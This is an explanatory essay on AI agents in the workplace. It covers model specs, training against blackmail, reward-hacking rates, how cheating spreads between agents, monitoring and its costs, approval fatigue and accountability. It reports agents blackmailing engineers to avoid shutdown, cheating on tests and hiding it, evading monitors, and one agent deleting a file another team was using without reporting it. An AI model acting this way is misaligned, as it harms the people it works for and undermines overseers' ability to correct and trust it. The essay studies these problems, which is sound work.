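Rules are easier to check than values. Anyone can see whether the agent paid without a photograph, but people might reasonably disagree about whether it treated a bereaved customer decently. However, following a rule leads to a bad result in some cases its writer didn't foresee, and a rulebook helps least where its principles conflict. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that several principles already dictate the same answer in many of its examples, so neither the model nor the reader learns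 what to do in a hard case.

### How well training instils values

Neither document has much effect unless the model applies it to situations that its training didn't include. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. The company had earlier put AI models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried different kinds of training to stop Claude from doing this.

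Training on examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the same examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the conduct, the rate fell to 3%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*.

A further experiment used training examples that were less like the test. In these "difficult advice" examples, the user faces an ethical dilemma, not the AI, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. About three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test. The model also did better on a separate, broader alignment assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and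 later models. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level.

Some values therefore carry over from advising other people to the model's own conduct. But Anthropic's staff designed both the training and the tests, and the lesson was unusually clear because nearly everybody condemns blackmail. People disagree far more about how patient a shop should be with a late refund claim, and a model could learn not to blackmail without learning how to handle such a claim.

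Baum offers a reason why alignment training might fail to carry over to ordinary tasks. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks and penalising them when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose that completing a task earns *R* and a detected violation costs *F*. If breaking the rule raises the chance of completing the task by Δ, and the monitor catches violations with probability *d*, then breaking the rule pays on average when

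Δ*R* > *dF*.

In an invented example where *R* is 1, *F* is 3, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 60% to 95%, the agent gains from breaking the rule if the monitor catches fewer than about 12% of violations. A better monitor helps, but more training can make the agent better at evading it. Baum adds that an agent able to tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect the rules only during that training. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often agents behave this way.

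One possible alternative to penalizing detected cheating is to direct whatever a model learns from it into a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and remove that set after training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. In small models with simple monitors, it could prevent even cheating that the monitor had missed.

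### How often agents meet the letter of a task and miss its intent

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well without doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan measures it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and gives the range of cheating rates across models.

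| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too wide to be due to chance, so a shop's choice of model matters a lot. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

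In one run, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file freed up space, as instructed, but a human colleague would have asked first.

More explicit instructions can reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated at a rate of 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and a warning increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.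 Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Complaints from ordinary use have a different emphasis. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model classified 43% as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, with some reports in several categories. It rated about 79% as harmless or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the reports can't give a rate of misbehavior because nobody knows how often people used agents without trouble. They suggest that users more often notice agents doing too much than agents cheating, perhaps partly because successful cheating is hard to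 notice.

### Bad habits that spread between agents

Agents, like clerks, follow custom where their instructions run out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

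Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

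Testing one agent alone could therefore give a shop false confidence in twenty working together. Vaid's agents seem to have treated the record as evidence of what people did there, as a new clerk might. But many of them learned a trick from seeing someone told off for it, when a clerk would usually learn to avoid it.

### An instruction to cut refund costs

Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to cut refund costs by 20%. The shop receives 10,000 claims a month for £90 each, and 3% of them are false. Paying every claim would cost £900,000 a month, so the agent has to save £180,000. Refusing every false claim would save only £27,000. The agent handles refunds and can't improve the coats, so it can save the other £153,000 only by refusing 1,700 valid claims.

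Without refusing any of them, it can ask for a second photograph and then a receipt, wait four days before each reply, and offer a voucher before it mentions a refund. Some customers give up. The monthly report then shows costs down by £180,000, with no valid claim refused. If each disappointed customer costs the shop £400, as in the earlier example, the shop has lost £680,000.

The manager made the original mistake by setting a target without stating its purpose. The instruction "Cut refund costs without deterring anyone with a valid claim" would have made it clear that the target was out of reach, and a well-behaved agent would have reported this. Setting the payoffs properly would have had the same effect.

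The shop should also have had standing rules that didn't depend on one manager's wording, such as asking for no more than one photograph and replying within two days. The model's developer can't sensibly set those details, because a jeweller may need more evidence than a clothes shop. But listing forbidden tactics has limits, as Kouremetis's results suggest, because an agent that may not ask for a second photograph can still send customers a confusing form.

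The developer should be the one to forbid lying, such as telling customers that a deadline has passed when it hasn't, because no legitimate shop needs that option. The developer should also make fair treatment the default, which OpenAI's values of human agency and care both support. The difficult case is a shop that deliberately orders its agent to be obstructive. The shop's instructions outrank the customer's, so the customer can rely only on limits that the shop can't remove, which have to come from the developer or the law.

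### Who should set the standards

Developers have a practical advantage because only they can train values into a model before anyone deploys it. Their standards also protect the customers of a shop that has never thought about such standards, or that profits from wearing people down. The main objection is that their choices reach too far. A poor default affects customers at every shop that uses the model and leaves it unchanged, not just one shop's customers, as a mean clerk would. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It says that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

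OpenAI's answer is to let deploying companies and users decide more for themselves. In October it moved the principle about controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now waive it, even though side effects often hurt people other than the user, as with the team that lost its file. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

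Employers know the work and lose money when they set the wrong standard, so a jeweller and a clothes shop should be free to ask for different evidence for a refund claim. Competition also gives shops some reason to be fair, because customers can leave. But it works poorly for refunds, since customers seldom learn how a shop handles claims until they have bought something.

The argument for letting the public set these standards is that agents' actions can harm people other than those who build or use them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include these third parties among the people whose values matter, and public institutions and norms, such as courts and shared customs, already fill many of the gaps in ordinary contracts. A law also binds every shop equally, so a fair shop doesn't lose business to an obstructive rival. But laws take years to pass, differ between countries, and can't specify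 details such as how many photographs a broken zip requires. So far the public can mostly just comment. OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, but it still decides what to do with the answers.

Employers have the strongest claim to set an agent's standards where only their own money is at stake, and the public has the strongest claim where a standard protects people who never agreed to the arrangement, such as customers with valid refund claims. Developers would still have to carry out what the public decided, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" even its own Spec. If a parliament banned obstructive refund procedures, the shop's agent would comply only as reliably as its training and instructions made it.

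## Oversight: how much of an agent's work people check

Instructions and training don't make an agent fully reliable, so its principal has to decide how much of its work people should check. Suppose the clothes shop now lets its agent order stock as well as handle refunds. The agent reads the sales figures, compares suppliers' prices, fills in an order and sends it. Oversight means watching this work with the power to correct or stop it. The shop's buyer could approve each step before the agent takes it, watch while the agent works, or review the order once it is complete.

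### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

If the buyer approves each action, the agent has to ask before it opens the sales records, emails a supplier or commits £4,000. Nothing irreversible can happen without the buyer's consent, but one long task can produce hundreds of requests, most of them trivial.

A buyer who monitors an agent lets it run and interrupts if something looks wrong. This takes attention for as long as the agent works, and it only helps if the buyer notices the problem in time.

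A buyer who reviews an agent's finished work reads one order, however many steps the agent took to produce it. The agent may already have sent the order by then. The order can also look sensible but rest on a mistake that the buyer can't see in it, such as counting returned coats as sales. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people also need to supervise agents while they work.

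Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is safest where mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million individual actions by the company's customers' agents. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in shops or hospitals.

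### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong order costs the shop *L* pounds. A check takes £30 of the buyer's time and catches 80% of errors, and the shop can correct any error it catches for free. If a share *p* of orders are wrong, a check saves 0.8*pL* on average. Checking therefore pays when

0.8*pL* > 30, or equivalently *p* > 30/(0.8*L*).

If a wrong order costs £1,000, checks are worth paying for only when the agent gets more than 3.75% of orders wrong. With an agent that gets 10% wrong, each £30 check saves £80 on average, so the buyer should check every order. If a newer agent gets only 2% wrong, the average saving falls to £16 and the buyer should stop checking.

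The shop then receives as many wrong deliveries as before. Out of 100 orders, the old agent got ten wrong and the buyer caught eight, so two got through. The new agent gets two wrong and nobody catches them. The shop has used the agent's fivefold improvement in reliability entirely to save time on checking. Its average cost per order falls from £50 (£30 for the check and £20 for missed errors) to £20.

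A shop that trusts its agent more will probably give it bigger jobs, so the greater capability that first made the buyer's checks not worth doing can later make them worthwhile again. If the agent starts ordering a whole season's coats, a mistake might cost £10,000. The error rate above which checking saves money then falls to 0.375%. The agent's error rate of 2% is more than five times that, and each check saves an average of £160.

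The need for checking depends on the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Checking an order is worthwhile when leaving it unchecked would lose the shop more than £37.50 on average. If an agent makes half as many mistakes but each one costs twice as much, its work needs as much checking as before.

The calculation assumes that the shop knows the error rate, but a shop that stops checking no longer measures it. If a supplier changes its catalogue and the rate climbs from 2% to 10%, the shop finds out from the wrong deliveries. Checking 50 orders in every 1,000 would cost £1,500 and catch about one error at the old rate and about four at the new one. At the old rate, these checks cost more than they save directly, but the shop can use them to tell when to resume full checking.

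The answer also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If £900 of each £1,000 loss falls on customers or suppliers, a shop that counts only its own £100 will use a threshold of 37.5% and skip many checks that would be worth their cost if it counted everyone's losses.

### Why agents favour people who check well

An employee who uses an agent may do all the work of checking but bear only part of the loss when something goes wrong. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) mathematically model how such an employee chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. In the model, workers choose whatever suits them best, and they know how good the agent is and how good they are at checking. They redo the task by hand if they catch an error, and they never mistake good work for bad.

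Huang and colleagues calculate a "verification surplus", which is a more general form of the shop's sum:

(1 − *p*ₐ) · [(*b* + *ℓ*)*p*ᵥᵥ − *C*] · *φ*(*s*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ᵥᵥ are the chances that the agent and the worker get the task right. The worker gains *b* from success, loses *ℓ* from failure, and spends effort *C* doing the task by hand. Checking with effort *s* catches an error with probability *φ*(*s*) and reduces the worker's payoff by *V*(*s*). The surplus is therefore the agent's error rate times the catch rate times the value of redoing a failed task, minus *V*(*s*). The shop's version left out the effort of redoing the work and the chance that the redone work is also wrong.

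Huang and colleagues' diagrams assume that the agent succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose there are two workers, and doing the task by hand costs each of them 2. Before the agent arrives, each worker gets a net benefit of 2.5 from a task, and the employer gets 6.9.

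The two workers were equally valuable before, and they now differ greatly only because one is better at spotting the agent's errors. The worker who is bad at spotting errors delegates without checking, because that gives them a benefit of 3.1. Success falls from 75% to 65%, and the employer's benefit falls to 4.9. For the worker who is good at spotting errors, checking is worth the effort. This worker delegates and catches about 59% of the agent's errors, so success rises to about 80% and the employer's benefit to 8.6.

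The model also predicts sudden changes. If delegating one task is better for the worker than doing it by hand, delegating all such tasks is better still, so the worker never delegates only some of them. With the numbers above, a poor checker does everything by hand if the effort of manual work is just under 1.4, and delegates everything unchecked if it is just over 1.4. That tiny difference between two workers lowers success by ten percentage points. A slight improvement in checking ability can also move a worker straight from manual work to delegation with substantial checking, but the shift from unchecked to lightly checked delegation is gradual. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the amount delegated, the jump out of manual work became smoother, but some workers still delegated too much.

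Improving an agent can temporarily leave the employer worse off. For example, a worker who checks poorly and has an effort cost of 1 starts delegating once the agent succeeds about 68% of the time, but the employer is worse off until the agent reaches about 74%. Above that, everyone gains. On any one task the problem disappears as agents improve, but it can return whenever the employer gives the agent a harder task.

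To show how their model could be applied to real data, Huang and colleagues used records of a clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got all 14 possible conditions right on 44.7% of the X-rays when working alone and 39.5% with an AI system's help, while the system alone got them all right on 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the system. The model predicts this pattern for someone who checks lightly, but the drop in the clinician's accuracy amounts to two X-rays. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases where the clinician had overruled a correct AI reading, which their model doesn't allow for.

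The model assumes that checking ability is fixed, so workers in it never get better or worse at checking. The practical recommendation is to train people in checking, or to reward checking where the employer can observe it, because both make checking worthwhile for the worker.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. They arrange tasks in order of how hard they are to automate, from *i* = 0 to *i* = 1, and give each task two costs:

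cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *w* · *t*ᵢ/*S*

*K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that agents can use, *w* for the wage, and *S* for the checker's experience. The feedback time *t*ᵢ is how long the result takes to show whether the work was good. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to show its result. At the shop, a wrong delivery shows up within days, but it may take a year to learn whether a stricter refund policy has driven customers away. Catalini and colleagues count this time as a cost even if reading the work takes minutes, because somebody remains answerable for the outcome until it is known.

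Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the work if verification costs less than a budget *B*. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching payments to orders | Runaway risk zone: planning the range for next winter |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: altering a coat by hand | Pure tacit zone: deciding which supplier to trust for the next ten years |

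The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one, because a firm can save money by using an agent whose work is too expensive to check. For example, an agent can write a persuasive plan for a clothing shop's next winter stock in minutes, but the shop won't know how good the plan was until it sees whether the coats sell.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, and computing power doubles so that agents can cheaply do 80% instead of 40%. The gap rises from -10 to 30 percentage points. The amount of unchecked work is a different measure. If tasks that are easy to automate are no easier or harder to check than others, half of the agents' work lacks an affordable check in both cases, or 20% of all tasks at first and 40% later. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the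 difference and use the gap as a rough indicator.

These formulas imply that agents can do every task cheaply as computing power grows without limit. They also imply that the share of tasks that agents can do and people can check never exceeds the share that people can check, and that a larger budget, more practice for checkers and faster feedback can each expand what people can check.

But the core model assumes that the two costs diverge. Computing power, *K*, appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so increasing it makes work cheaper to do but no cheaper to check. The model also takes the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given. It assumes that people do less routine work as agents do more, so checkers lose experience of that work. A separate equation assumes that agents' behaviour drifts away from what people want as the gap widens, unless people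 spend enough time correcting it. Catalini and colleagues don't test any of these assumptions against data.

Catalini and colleagues' assumption about verification fits the plan for next winter, because computers can't test the plan against next winter's sales before those sales happen. It fits software less well, because better tests can reveal within minutes a fault that users might have taken months to find. Their full theory allows for agents checking other agents, but they expect the agents to share blind spots.

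The fixed budget is also questionable. In the shop's calculation, a check is worth at most 0.8*pL. For an agent that gets 2% of orders wrong, that is £16 on an ordinary order and £160 on a season's coats. A firm that moves its agent to riskier work therefore has reason to spend more on checking, provided it bears the losses itself. In an extension of their theory, Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that expert checkers go to fields such as healthcare and defence because failure is expensive for the firms there.

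Using more experienced checkers can make checking more expensive. An expert who works twice as fast as a novice but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues think this could make expert checking too expensive for some of the work that needs it most.

### What experienced users do

People who use agents every day have no formula for deciding how much to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can set it to approve everything automatically. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions chose it in over 40%.

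Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when it goes wrong, and they may also be better at recognizing when that is. Figures from Anthropic's own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent would produce the same pattern even if users got no better at monitoring it.

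The same data could also reflect declining care, since someone tired of clicking "approve" will turn on auto-approval as readily as a skilled monitor. Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance either. When Claude sorted interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

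Users who have turned off permission requests can reject an action only by interrupting, so the switch to auto-approval would raise interruptions by itself, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, going from 20% to 40% auto-approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupted about 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without it. That difference is very large, so harder tasks or closer attention probably contributed.

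Anthropic's data on other companies' agents is less reassuring. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If mistakes on complex tasks do more harm, those tasks would warrant more checking. Anthropic says people are less involved in them because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

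Anthropic counted only how often users stepped in, not how many serious errors they missed, so its data can't distinguish skilled monitoring from declining care. The length of the work also matters, because habits that worked for short turns may not work for an agent that runs for hours. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, before falling back somewhat. By METR's measure, one of the best models at the time had a time horizon of nearly five hours, and horizons have since grown several times longer.

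### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared project as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the project. These requests leave a record of who checked what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

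By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and they attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI with reasonable confidence. The rest of the doubling came from a rise that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have been due to AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
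|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more active developers. For every 100 pull requests before, people reviewed 89 and left 11. For every 310 after, they reviewed about 211 and left about 99, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

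The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, and each handled about twice as many requests. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many this way as before, and still commented on about three a month.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The missing reviews may therefore have rarely caught serious problems, in which case they would not be worth doing under the checking calculation. But developers usually undo a change because it has visibly broken something. The researchers warn that their measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

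The decline in review was not limited to AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came from a few very productive people. Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%, so their work was already reviewed less often than most.

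According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members. This is unexpected, since newcomers know the code least, but the comparison doesn't rule out that they were making simpler changes.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Between 13% and 23% let it generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that growing review volume drove people to use AI for review.

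The company that He and colleagues studied kept work moving by checking less of it. Elsewhere, the number of finished products has grown much more slowly than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

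Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits (individual saved changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install). Agents that work alongside the programmer had the most uneven effect. The effect of these agents alone was to raise lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

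Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review pull requests and prepare releases, and AI has sped up those stages much less. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. Suppose a final product depends equally on code and human review, with that elasticity. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of review, both relative to their starting levels, output is

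(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code grows 2.8 times and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%, so nearly all further gains would have to come from doing more review or needing less review.

Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from how gains shrink at each stage and did not measure the hours people spent reviewing. Releases may also contain more changes than before, so a 30% rise could understate the growth in finished work. But people don't seem to be using much more software. Across four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in those apps' total use during the first three months after launch.

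### Approval fatigue

The checking calculation assumes a fixed 80% catch rate, but people get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves 13 requests for every one they reject will come to expect to approve the next one.

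Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that this undermines oversight. An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to follow them while pursuing their own goal, and has to judge whether each requested step is both useful and safe. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning when a rare dangerous request arrives.

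Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill they need to judge it, which Mitchell and colleagues summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: as a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so this training could lead agents to write more reassuring summaries, and users would then check their work even less.

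Decades of research on cockpits and control rooms have documented lapses of attention, but the claim that agents erode their users' skills rests on early studies, many of them about chatbots, and on users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but don't show it happening.

Even a temporary loss of attention can make the shop's checks no longer worth their cost. If fatigue cuts the buyer's catch rate from 80% to 40%, and the agent gets 10% of orders wrong, the buyer misses six errors in every 100 orders instead of two, while each check still costs £30. For errors that cost £1,000, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile doubles to 7.5%. If the agent gets 5% of orders wrong, checking is therefore worthwhile only while the buyer is alert.

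Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose reduce the number of approval requests. The shop could let the agent order up to £500 from known suppliers without asking, have software check the sums, and show the buyer the week's larger orders together so that related decisions appear side by side. Anthropic also opposes requiring a person to approve every action, and argues that what matters is whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

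Other remedies slow the buyer down on purpose. Before seeing the agent's order, the buyer could write down how many coats the shop needs, so that the agent's figure doesn't become the starting point. At important moments, the system could ask the buyer what evidence would change their mind.

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to measure how well oversight works. Falling review times with a constant approval rate would be a warning sign. A more direct test is to plant known errors, or "canaries". If the shop hides 20 wrong orders among the real ones and the buyer catches 16, the assumed catch rate of 80% looks about right. If the buyer catches only eight, they need a break or a change of duties. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but not from one of 70%.

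The remaining proposals concern the job itself. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure that the person who approves an order doesn't benefit from approving it, and drop targets that reward volume. The software company had such a target, which counted every approved pull request.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent acts. Another suggestion is that agents should explain themselves better, but they answer that explanations also take attention to read, can be wrong, and may increase unjustified trust. They concede that their remedies have drawbacks. Users may prefer systems that let them rely on AI more, and a log of how long each person spends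 on a review is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

Careful checks are also slower. Suppose writing down an estimate first doubles the cost of a check to £60 and keeps the catch rate at 80%. The threshold is then 7.5% for an ordinary order and 0.75% for a season's coats. If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong, the buyer should check only a small sample of ordinary orders and focus on the coats.

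## Accountability at work: who feels responsible for an agent's errors

A buyer who is accountable for an agent's orders has more reason to check them than one who expects someone else to be blamed for mistakes. Being accountable means having to explain what went wrong and perhaps losing a bonus or a job. Companies that use agents often don't make clear who is accountable. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should take responsibility when AI systems go wrong.

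### Causing, approving and controlling

Suppose the shop's agent orders 400 coats too many because it counted returned coats as sales. A technician had connected the agent to a sales table that doesn't mark returns. The buyer approved the order along with 89 others that day, and the director had decided that one buyer could handle 90 orders a day.

The agent caused the surplus, though the technician's table contributed. Causing a loss is different from being accountable for it, because people regularly answer for others' mistakes, as a head chef does when a trainee burns a dish.

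Approving something is also different from controlling it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is effective control and comes from taking the initiative and having the information. The buyer had formal authority over the coats, but the agent had read the sales figures and worked out the number, so it had most of the real authority. The buyer could have regained some by opening the sales table. The director never saw the order but controlled how long the buyer could spend on it.

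Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. People may come to see an agent as responsible, but only people and organisations can lose money, a job or a reputation. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, which may prevent the next mistake but doesn't penalise the agent or cover the loss already caused. Matthew Kropp, one of the four researchers, similarly says in Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) that nobody can hire or fire an AI system, so a person has to be responsible for the process.

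Some workplaces already talk as if the agent were to blame. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a company with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to an error by saying "Kevin made a mistake." If the shop's staff accepted that explanation for the coats, they would never examine the sales table or the buyer's workload.

### The org chart experiment

Wiles and colleagues tested whether calling an AI system an employee changes how carefully people check its work. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In January 2026, 857 of the respondents returned for the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

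Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Finance managers read budgets and HR managers read job descriptions. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) gives two of the errors: a contract said to cut costs when the attached spreadsheet showed them rising, and an entry-level job requiring more than ten years' experience.

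Everyone received the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three accounts of where the documents came from. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

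Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average review score was almost identical for the AI tool and the AI employee, with a margin of error of about four points out of 100, so a large average effect is unlikely. A smaller effect could have gone undetected, partly because about a quarter of the tool group later misreported who had drafted the documents.

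The label did make a difference among managers whose organisations list agents on their charts.

| Outcome | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Organisations listing agents, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (out of 100) | 48 | under 1 point | 44 | −7 points |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | under 1 point | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could be costly | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
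| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 to −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

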